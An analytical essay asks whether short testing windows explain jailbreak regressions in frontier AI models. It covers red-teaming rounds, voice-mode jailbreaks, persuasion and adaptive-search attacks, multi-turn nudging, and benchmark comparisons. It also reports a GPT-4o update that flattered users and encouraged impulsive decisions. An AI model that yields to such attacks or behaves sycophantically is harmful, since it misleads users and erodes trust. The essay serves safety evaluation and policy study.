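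Anthropic has proposed judging jailbreaks by four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can obtain the method. By these standards, NeuralTrust's jailbreak of GPT-5 was easy to use and obtain but probably added little capability. The institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked for far more tasks but took specialists six hours to develop. Extra testing probably does most to remove easy, public jailbreaks, but it has so far done much less to remove every universal jailbreak that specialists can find.

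A developer that runs short of time can also choose to risk making a model too strict rather than too easy to jailbreak. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier that blocked much harmless work. It explained that holding the model back to improve the safeguards further would have delayed general access "by weeks or months", so it released the model and refined the classifier afterwards. Users got a worse product for a while, but the shortage of time didn't obviously make it easier to jailbreak.

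### Retesting after a late fix

The evidence better fits a narrower version of the time explanation, in which testers find a jailbreak late, the developer changes the safeguards, and nobody outside the company has time to attack the changed system before it launches. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5. The schedule was even tighter with GPT-5, since OpenAI was still patching one of the institute's jailbreaks on launch day.

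Rerunning the original attack shows whether a repair works against that attack, and a program can often do this in hours. Looking for variations that get round the repair takes new work by skilled people. OpenAI's drop from 10.0% to 0% for GPT-5.6 came from rerunning the original attack, while the institute's repeated rounds also produced new attacks.

A hypothetical schedule shows why the last repair often goes untested. Suppose testers need one working day to find a universal jailbreak, the developer needs three days to repair it, and installing the repair on the testers' version takes another day, so each round lasts five days. In an eight-day window, the testers find a second jailbreak on day six, and the model launches before the developer has finished repairing it. A 20-day window fits four complete rounds, but the fourth repair is ready only at the end of day 20, so nobody can test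 it before launch.

A longer testing window therefore helps only if the developer stops changing the system before the window ends, or if the testers eventually find nothing. Even a round that finds nothing can be misleading. If each round has an 80% chance of exposing a new universal jailbreak, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four rounds will find none. A developer that launched after the first such round would still be releasing a system that the next round would have an 80% chance of breaking.

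The chance of finding a jailbreak falls over time only if repairs remove whole classes of attack. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, so the repairs evidently hadn't made them rare. Several rounds of testing gave OpenAI a much better idea of how weak its safeguards were, but the institute still broke them in the last one.

A faulty configuration was the immediate obstacle to verifying OpenAI's jailbreak fix for GPT-5.5, which was more a mistake than a shortage of time. But a later launch date would have let OpenAI correct the mistake and send the institute a working version. Rerunning the original jailbreak and trying variations for another day or two might have delayed the release by less than a week. OpenAI decided to launch without that check. The fix may have worked anyway, so the case is only weak evidence that a jailbreak survived.

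Fable 5's new classifier got an outside test before the public could use it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" the model. Export controls prevented Anthropic from putting Fable 5 back on general sale until the government was satisfied, so the return date depended on the checks.

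## Old and new models tested with the same attacks

Scores from two different tests are a poor guide to whether a new model is easier to jailbreak than the old one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in the previous edition. The new edition covers different models, prompts, attacks and judges, and it warns against reading the drop as evidence of safer models.

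### Eight models and 726 prompts

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares two generations of models from four developers. The researchers work at Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI. They first tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus, and later tested their successors.

Twenty-six red teamers wrote 726 prompts about illegal activities, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half used only text, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image. The researchers sent each prompt to each model through its API, the interface that other programs use, and ended the conversation after one answer. Annotators who didn't know which model had answered rated the harm from 1 to 5, producing 82,256 ratings. Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack.

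Ford and colleagues give two sets of success rates, one in the main text and one in an appendix. For the older models, the two disagree badly:

| Model | Main text: with images | Main text: text only | Appendix: with images | Appendix: text only | Appendix: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 4.3% | 9% | 30% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 26.2% | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | under 3% | under 3% | 5% | 12% | 9% |
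| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 19% | about 20% | 19% | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 72% | 63% | 61% | 63% | 62% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 36% | 32% | 47% | 31% | 39% |
| Qwen Omni | 35.4% | 33.5% | 35% | 33% | 34% |

Text prompts worked six times as often on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o according to the paper's main text, but slightly less often according to its appendix.

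The appendix is almost certainly right, or close to it. Ford and colleagues state that success rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for Claude, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Those figures are the percentage-point differences between the appendix's overall rates, and they don't follow from the main text. The appendix also includes a count of every rating, and 19.2% of GPT-4o's ratings are above 1. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), which published the older models' results earlier, also gives 19% for GPT-4o. It gives about 11% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which also matches the count, so Claude's real rise was probably nearer 8.5 points than 10.

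All of GPT-5's increase came from mild cases. "Mildly harmful" ratings, which mean a negligible impact, made up 13.9% of its total, up from 4.0% for GPT-4o. If only "moderately harmful" or worse counts as a successful attack, the success rate fell from 15.2% to 12.7%, and the share of "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. Claude's success rate by this stricter standard rose from 5.7% to 8.2%.

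Both newer models also refused less often. The share of ratings in which annotators flagged a flat refusal fell from 63% for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5, and from 13% to about 1% for Claude. A flat refusal contains nothing to object to, but some annotators may find an answer that explains the problem or offers safer help mildly harmful. That could account for much of the increase. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the changes to a particular cause, because they could see only the API's responses, not the training data, the safety training or any moderation around the model.

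#### Three annotators

Seventeen annotators rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. Apparently nobody rated both, since the analysis counts 29 people in all. If the second group was more likely to rate an answer as mildly harmful, GPT-5 would look worse than GPT-4o even if it were no easier to jailbreak.

A follow-up in May 2026 makes this look likely. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, tried the same prompts in Spanish. They had only nine Spanish-speaking annotators, so they kept nine of the 12 English-speaking ones, chosen to match on characteristics such as age and gender. The English results changed a great deal:

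| Models | Older model | Newer model, 12 annotators | Newer model, 9 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19.2% | 26.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 10.7% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| Pixtral 12B and Large | 62.4% | 54.9% | 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Omni | 38.6% | 33.9% | 31.2% |

With nine annotators instead of twelve, the regressions in GPT and Claude largely disappear. If both papers used the same answers, which seems likely from the numbers of ratings, the three omitted annotators must have marked about 52% of GPT-5's answers as harmful, compared with 18% for the other nine. The GPT regression is therefore weak evidence of anything OpenAI did, because it depends on three people's judgement.

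The follow-up's summary overstates GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o. Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the GPT-4o figure covers only English, while the GPT-5 figure averages English with Spanish, in which the attacks worked less well. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%.

Even with nine annotators, the regression remains for image prompts, where the attack success rate rose from 8.4% for GPT-4o to 18.6% for GPT-5. For text prompts, it fell from 30.1% to 17.7%. Ying and colleagues had found something similar one generation earlier, when GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4V on certain image attacks but not on text attacks. The GPT-5 result still relies on two separate groups of annotators and a very low threshold for harm.

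### Patched predecessors

By the time a new model comes out, its predecessor may have had a year or more of repairs. For example, attacks might succeed against a model 30% of the time at launch and 15% a year later, when its successor launches with a rate of 20%. Testers who compare the two models then will report a rise of five percentage points, although the new model was less vulnerable at launch than the old one was. The five-point rise is the right figure for a customer deciding whether to switch, but judging the tests before each release requires comparing the launch versions.

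Ford and colleagues give product names such as "GPT-4o" rather than snapshots, the dated versions that some developers keep available, so it isn't clear which versions they tested. They tested the newer models between October 2025 and January 2026, two to five months after GPT-5's launch. They give no test date for the older models, but Van Doren and Ford published those results in September 2025, 16 months after GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI could therefore have been patching GPT-4o for over a year before it was tested. SPLX's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o has the same problem.

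Using old attacks tends to bias comparisons the other way, in favor of new models, because developers can train new models against published attacks. *JailMeter* tested 11 published methods on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that they generally succeeded less often against newer models than older ones. The trend was especially clear within each family. This counts against the idea that models in general are getting easier to jailbreak, but attacks invented after a model's training might give a different result.

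With open-weight models, later patches don't distort the comparison. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can test the original release years later. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tests four generations of Gemma, Google's open-weight family, on the same 400 harmful prompts. The prompts succeeded 5.2% of the time against each of the first two generations, 11.3% against Gemma 3 and 4.6% against Gemma 4. If Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 were equally robust, a gap that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. A program that evolved the prompts into stronger attacks raised the success rates by 8 to 22 percentage points, and Gemma 3 was still the weakest.

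The evidence that Gemma 3 regressed is therefore convincing, and Gemma 4 reversed the regression. But we can't tell from the rates whether Google tested Gemma 3 for less time, trained it on different data or wanted it to refuse less.

### Three Claude models

Franco (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared more recent models in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its update, Fable 5.1, with the same 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking AI model tried each request in two ways. In the first, it searched for a wording that worked, revising its attempts based on the answers. In the second, it reworded the request once to make it more persuasive. Five AI models from different companies then judged the answers, and an attack counted as a success only if at least four agreed.

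| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

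The attacks' overall success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Part of the change reflects how often the models answered. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of attempts, but when it answered, adaptive search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. The difference in persuasion is harder to explain this way. Among answered attempts, persuasion succeeded almost 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, which Franco considers a real regression.

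Unfortunately, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer version of the attacking model. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised both success rates about equally and shouldn't have made Fable 5.1 look safer on any topic. Yet adaptive search on child-safety requests succeeded 5.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, down from 10.2% against Fable 5.

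The second argument is better than the first. An attacker's skill could easily matter more in persuasion, which rewords a request only once, than in a search, which gives a weak attacker several chances to correct itself. Franco acknowledges that running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but hasn't done it. The version of Fable 5 also matters, because Anthropic added a stricter classifier when the model returned to the market in July 2026.

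The *AI Security Leaderboard* shows no change over some of the same releases. Its searches found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But with its 75% threshold, it can't detect changes as small as those Franco measured.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute compares models by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, that time rose roughly 40-fold, from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, but only the second system required a new attack.

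The institute doesn't name the systems or say that the same developer made both, so the second may not be the successor of the first. Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended areas. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described another case from his work at the institute, in which a model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

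Davies calls the time taken "a pretty rough metric", and luck affects any search. If two systems are equally hard to break and experts find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the chance that the second search lasts at least r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r), or about 2% for a 42-fold difference. The institute presumably also picked this pair because it shows progress so well. Still, luck can't easily explain why the second system needed a new attack. Whoever made the two systems, some safeguards became much stronger while testers were complaining about shrinking testing windows.

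Better safeguards don't seem to come automatically with more capable models. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. In a straight-line fit, capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, reports similarly limited improvement in newer models. For example, GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o, but not correspondingly harder to attack.

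The institute instead credits the effort and money that companies put into safeguards. The biggest improvements it found followed new safety training, extra monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks. Davies's example of a single model supports this view. The model had the same launch date for every kind of request, so a short testing window can't by itself explain why it took 30 times as long to jailbreak for biology requests as for other harmful requests. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests.

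The institute counts testing as part of investment in safeguards, alongside building and deploying defences. But a developer could test for a long time without having strong defences, or build strong defences and test them only briefly. For example, three months of testing a model that has only refusal training could show in detail how weak it is, while a good classifier that took a year to build might be tested for just a week. The institute gives no figures for what any company spent or how long it tested, so its explanation is the judgement of people who have worked closely with developers, not a measured effect.

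### Adding testing time to the comparison

Running the same attacks on an old and a new model can show whether the new one is easier to jailbreak, and by roughly how much. Linking the difference to testing time also requires knowing how long the developer tested each model.

The records are too thin to show whether shorter testing caused the regressions, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 allow a rough check. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of red teaming for GPT-5, while two outside groups had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. If short testing were a major cause, Claude should have fared clearly worse than GPT against the same prompts. Attack success rose by 7 to 9 points for both with 12 annotators and hardly changed for either with nine. This is only a faint hint that testing time mattered little, because the Sonnet 4.5 figure excludes Anthropic's own testing and a proper comparison would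 need comparable testing figures for GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5.

Models can also differ in their weaknesses without any deliberate change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models that went through the same training in separate runs, using 3,212 adversarial prompts. The models' vulnerability to each prompt had an average correlation of 0.811, where identical weaknesses would give 1. Keeping the run the same but changing the safety-training data lowered the correlation by about another 0.26. A new model may therefore fail on a dozen prompts that its predecessor resisted and resist a dozen that its predecessor failed on. A tester with a small set of attacks could mistake this for a regression.

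A convincing study would need launch-day snapshots, identical attacks and recorded tester-hours for many releases. Researchers would need about 29 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly strong correlation (0.5) between tester-hours and the change in attack success at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to control for spending on safeguards, because a company that pays for more testing probably pays for better classifiers too.

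A developer could learn from a single release whether its testing was too short by recording when its testers found each jailbreak. If they were still finding serious new ones in the last week of testing, there's a good case that it ended too early.

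## Other causes: new channels, looser refusal rules and release decisions

A new model can be easier to jailbreak than its predecessor because it has new channels, because its refusal rules are looser, or because its developer decided to launch it with known faults. In each case, it helps to ask whether longer testing would have changed the outcome.

### GPT-4o's voice mode

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode when it announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but launched the model that day with only text output. It planned to release the voice mode to a small group of paying users in late June. According to 9to5Google (2024), OpenAI postponed this on 25 June by at least a month and said the full release would come towards the fall. One reason was that OpenAI wanted the model to get better at detecting and refusing certain content. Bloomberg's *OpenAI delays launch of voice assistant to address safety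 issues* reports that the company also needed to prepare its infrastructure for millions of users, so it isn't clear that the work on refusals alone would have caused a delay.

All four phases of GPT-4o's external red teaming covered audio, and OpenAI asked the red teamers to focus on the risks that speech introduced. If OpenAI had released the voice mode with the text version on 13 May, it would have done so without the last six weeks of that testing.

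Some of the risks could not have existed in a text-only model. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI built a classifier to cut off such answers and reported that it caught every meaningful case in internal tests. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify people by their voices 83% of the time, compared with 98% for the released version. OpenAI gives no date for the early version, so this improvement may have come before the delay, but it shows that developers can fix faults in a new channel if they have time.

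OpenAI reused its text tests to check whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech. A speech synthesiser converted each prompt to audio, and a program scored the text of GPT-4o's answer. The model avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time with typed prompts and 93% with spoken ones.

OpenAI acknowledged several gaps in this method. A synthetic voice doesn't cover all the intonations, background noise and cross-talk of real conversations. A transcript doesn't capture problems with how the answer sounds. Prompts that contain equations or code are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI skipped or edited them. Running the same tests for another month would not have closed these gaps.

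People who talked to GPT-4o noticed some problems that tests with synthesised speech had missed. They found signs that its safeguards weakened when the sound was poor, there was noise or an echo, or someone interrupted the model. OpenAI called the evidence anecdotal and listed the problem among those for which its defences were "nascent or still in development". It published this on 8 August, before the planned full release, so it knew about the weakness while it still had time to work on it.

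A new channel also adds exposure however long the developer tests it. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 5% of typed prompts and 7% of spoken ones. If every typed prompt that failed also failed when spoken, an attacker who could use either channel would get unsafe answers to 7% of the prompts. If no prompt failed both ways, the total would be 12%. More testing might lower both rates, but the attacker could still use whichever channel was weaker. Longer testing can therefore remedy a channel that the developer neglected, but the developer can avoid the extra exposure entirely only by not offering the channel.

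#### A voice jailbreak from May 2024

The best-known attack on GPT-4o's voice mode appeared within weeks of the launch. In *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2024) played 30 forbidden questions to the ChatGPT app. It answered 23.3% of the time when the questions were asked without a jailbreak. Adding well-known text jailbreaks, read aloud by a synthesiser, lowered the rate to 3.3%. A jailbreak designed for spoken conversation raised it to 77.8% (70 of 90 attempts).

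The text jailbreaks probably did worse than plain questions because OpenAI had a filter for them. Shen and colleagues found that the app usually refused these prompts even when the attached question was simple arithmetic. Many were also too long for a conversation, taking almost three minutes to read aloud on average, and the app sometimes started answering before it had heard the question.

The attack may not have reached the new voice mode. Shen and colleagues describe their target as GPT-4o's voice mode, but they used the public app in May, before OpenAI gave the new mode to its first group of users. The voice option available then read out the chatbot's replies, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT’s advanced voice mode upgrade* (2024). That option used one model to turn speech into text, the language model to answer in text, and a third model to read the answer aloud.

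If Shen and colleagues tested the older arrangement, GPT-4o received their attack as ordinary text, and the attack might have worked just as well typed. The 77.8% figure would then be weak evidence about the risks of speech, and it couldn't show that OpenAI had rushed the new feature. The small test by Ying and colleagues, in which spoken jailbreaks worked slightly less often than typed ones, may have the same limitation because they published it in June 2024.

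Shen and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, so OpenAI knew of the attack before it released the new voice mode. If the attack still worked after the release, the reason can't have been that OpenAI lacked time to discover it.

### Safe completions

When a developer deliberately relaxes its refusal policy, longer testing won't bring back the old refusals. OpenAI made such a change with GPT-5. It had trained earlier models mainly to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it, but GPT-5's training focused on whether the answer itself was safe (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

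The old approach made models too sensitive to wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 responded to the engineering version by withholding the details and offering safety advice and other kinds of help.

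GPT-5 learned to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests fully, gives general information when a detailed answer would be risky, and declines the rest with a brief reason and a suggestion of something safer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a score for each answer, the score was

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety and therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but unhelpful, so it gets little reward. The best strategy is usually to help as much as the rules allow.

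OpenAI relaxed its refusal rules at the same time. Its earlier policy on illegal activity required models to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A model can now answer a question about how car thieves operate, for instance, with a broad overview of commonly known methods. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

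#### How a policy change becomes a regression

Looser refusal rules can greatly change an outside researcher's results. Suppose a researcher sends the same 100 requests to an old model and a new one. The old policy forbids all 100, but the new policy allows a general answer to 20 of them. The old model answers 5 of the 80 that are still forbidden and 1 of the other 20. The new model answers 4 of the 80 and gives permitted overviews for 18 of the 20. If the researcher counts every answer as a failure, the failure rate rises from 6% to 22%, although it falls from 6.25% to 5% on the requests that both policies forbid.

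OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-5's reasoning version with o3 used the same standard for both. Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each against OpenAI's policy. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones.

A grader that applies OpenAI's new policy might favour the model trained on it, but Yuan and colleagues also hired people to judge answers to 2,000 of the prompts without seeing the policy. These reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% for o3, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have looked safer only because OpenAI had changed its definition of safe. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides its safety training.

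#### Requests that are still forbidden

The new training could nevertheless make a model easier to push into answers that the policy still forbids. Because the reward multiplies two scores, a slightly unsafe answer can earn more than a perfectly safe one. In an invented example, a cautious overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.6. A more detailed answer that slightly violates the policy might score 0.9 and 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. OpenAI can prevent this by penalizing small violations more heavily. But the older method, which rewarded correct refusals, would not have encouraged the model to give answers close to the policy's limits.

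Yuan and colleagues found a small effect in this direction. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini with the same data and amount of safety training, changing only the method. Compared with the version trained to refuse, the version trained on safe completions did better on prompts with an unclear purpose but slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably mild, since unsafe answers from the safe-completion models were generally less harmful. Graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

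Deliberate attackers might gain more from looser refusal rules than ordinary users. Yuan and colleagues describe jailbreaks that open with a legitimate-sounding question and then nudge the model from general discussion towards practical details. A model that offers an overview instead of refusing gives such an attacker something to build on. But a model trained to watch its own output should be harder to fool about a question's purpose. The experiments can't show which effect is larger because the prompts came from normal ChatGPT traffic rather than jailbreak attempts. The companies that jailbroke GPT-5 on its first day spread their attacks over several messages, but nobody could try the same attacks on a GPT-5 trained the old way for comparison.

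A longer testing window could help here, even though it wouldn't change the policy. Red teamers could use the time to find out how often a permitted overview leads to a forbidden answer, and OpenAI could then train the model to stop sooner.

Developers can also make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a method for doing this and describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI changed the style of its models' answers and which requests they refuse at the same time, so it is harder to tell which change an outsider has measured.

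### OpenAI's looser rules in 2025

GPT-5 continued a shift that OpenAI had begun months earlier. On 12 February 2025 the company revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a commitment to "intellectual freedom" and the principle that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion. The revised spec still forbade instructions for building a bomb and violations of personal privacy. Around the same time, OpenAI removed warnings that told ChatGPT users they had raised a sensitive topic, according to heise online's *Model Specs*.

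OpenAI reported that its models followed the new document much better than its best system of May 2024. It believed most of the improvement came from better training but acknowledged that some might come from the changed policy. Outsiders also have difficulty separating these two causes when a score gets worse, and they usually know less about what changed.

OpenAI then loosened its rules for images in March, when it built a new image generator into GPT-4o. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas". ChatGPT had refused, for example, to make a person in a picture look heavier, which Jang said implied that being heavy was offensive. OpenAI now allowed pictures of public figures unless they opted out, and hate symbols in some educational and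 cultural contexts. It kept stricter protections for people under 18.

A test designed for DALL-E, OpenAI's older image generator, would have counted many of these changes as failures. Willison noted in *Introducing 4o image generation* that the policy on public figures was much more permissive than DALL-E's. The new generator could also do more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) mentions photorealistic pictures and the ability to transform an image the user supplies. Because OpenAI loosened its rules and added capabilities in the same launch, a simple comparison with DALL-E would not separate the effects of the two.

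More testing time would not have made OpenAI refuse pictures it had decided to allow, but it could have helped with hate symbols. Jang wrote that the company was still "iterating on technical methods" to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, so OpenAI had loosened its rule on them before finishing the tools to enforce the restrictions that remained.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google reported one of the clearest safety regressions that any developer has documented in its own models. In April 2025, it released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company report soon afterwards showed that the new model broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 percentage points for text and 9.6 points for answers about images, according to *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*.

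By June, when Google moved the model from preview to general release, both figures were worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the two versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Change from Gemini 2.0 Flash, in percentage points | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Rule violations, other languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Rule violations, answers about images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
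| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

The apparent deterioration between April and June may partly come from a change in the test. Google says it had improved its evaluations and that the results weren't comparable with those in earlier model cards. Yet the April figures for text and image violations match those it had already published, so Google may have carried them over from the older test instead of measuring the preview again.

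Google said the regression occurred because it had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely and because the model was more willing to engage with prompts that its predecessors may have refused by mistake. GPT-4.1 had a similar trade-off, as it also followed instructions more literally. Google's staff read the flagged answers and concluded that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor violations. Most of the minor violations were answers to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work such as historical fiction.

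A second test supports Google's view that the problem was limited. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts they kept secret from the developers, found Gemini 2.5 Flash about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash. But these evaluators also worked within Google's process, and Google published no figures for the test.

Like the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, these results give only changes in violation rates and don't measure jailbreaks directly. They are still relevant because users don't need a jailbreak when a model breaks the rules in response to a plain request.

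Nobody outside Google can tell whether the company knew about the regression when it launched the preview. Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) noted in April that Google hadn't yet published a report on the model, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Google did know about the regression before the general release. It had already reported one in the preview and had more than a month to respond, but it released a version with a larger measured regression. It had judged the violations tolerable, so more testing would probably have led to the same decision.

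Text violations fell in later versions, by 3.1 points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, another 3.9 points in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* and another 1.35 points in *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which dates from July 2026. Adding up all the changes since Gemini 2.0 Flash would put the 2026 model 0.35 points above it. Google keeps revising its tests, so the sum is only a rough guide. It suggests that Google took about a year and three releases to reverse the earlier rise, far longer than any testing window critics have asked for.

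### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Although this was not a jailbreak, the case is useful because OpenAI described in unusual detail what its testers had noticed before the launch and why it released the update anyway.

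OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good on their own. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although it had been discussing the risk for some time and had related research under way. It had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

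Repeating the evaluations for another month would almost certainly have given the same favourable results, because none of them measured sycophancy. Extra time could have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate the testers' doubts. A few days might have been enough for that, since the company already had people studying the problem. OpenAI says it went ahead because users in the trial responded positively, and its account doesn't mention a deadline.

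OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday ordinary use had made it clear that the model was behaving badly. The company changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday. The testers had been right, but under OpenAI's rules at the time, a personality problem wasn't a reason to block a launch. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over such problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

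Jailbreak testers can face the same situation. A red teamer may sense that a new model is easier to jailbreak over a long conversation, while the standard benchmark shows no change. If the company's rule is to trust the benchmark, the red teamer's warning won't delay the launch, however many weeks the team has had for testing.

The episode also shows that a model can change a lot between high-profile launches. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new training. The company says it red-teams frontier models and risky new products, so routine updates may get less red teaming. An update could therefore make a model easier to jailbreak long after its original testing ended, and longer testing before the first launch would not have prevented that.

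### Commercial pressure

People who blame haste can reasonably answer much of this evidence. Pressure to release a product may lead a company both to shorten its testing and to ship faults it already knows about. If so, a decision to launch with a known weakness is not evidence against haste.

A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose that a serious fault would cost a company $20 million after launch. Another week of open-ended testing has a 10% chance of finding and fixing such a fault, so it is worth $2 million. If testers have already found the fault, a week of repairs has an 80% chance of removing it and is worth $16 million. The company's choice depends on what a week's delay would cost:

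- At $1 million, it should make the repair, and it should run the extra week of testing even if it knows of no fault.
- At $5 million, it would skip the extra testing but still repair a known fault.
- At $20 million, it would launch without doing either.

A company that won't delay a launch by a week to fix a known fault would be even less willing to delay it by a week to look for unknown ones. On this view, known faults at launch suggest that testing was probably too short as well.

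However, a company might also launch with a known fault under very little commercial pressure, simply because it considered the fault minor. If it expected the fault to cost it only $1 million, a week of repairs would be worth $800,000, and a delay costing $1 million would be too expensive. Google gave this kind of explanation for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An outsider who sees only the launch can't tell whether the company was in a great hurry or considered the fault minor.

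Commercial pressure can also make models less safe without shortening any test. OpenAI loosened its image rules while competitors such as xAI were imposing fewer restrictions, and The Decoder suggested that this competition might be pushing OpenAI to keep pace. Jang gave a different reason, that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. Both motives could have played a part. For the sycophantic update, customers' ratings were used in training, so the desire to please them shaped the model directly, and a company with no launch date could have made the same mistake.

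If a regulator required every developer to test for two more months but commercial pressure stayed the same, testers would find more faults. Developers would repair some and knowingly ship the others, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's measured weakness against prompt injection. The extra time would do more good if developers also had to fix serious faults, or at least publish the ones they decided to leave unfixed.

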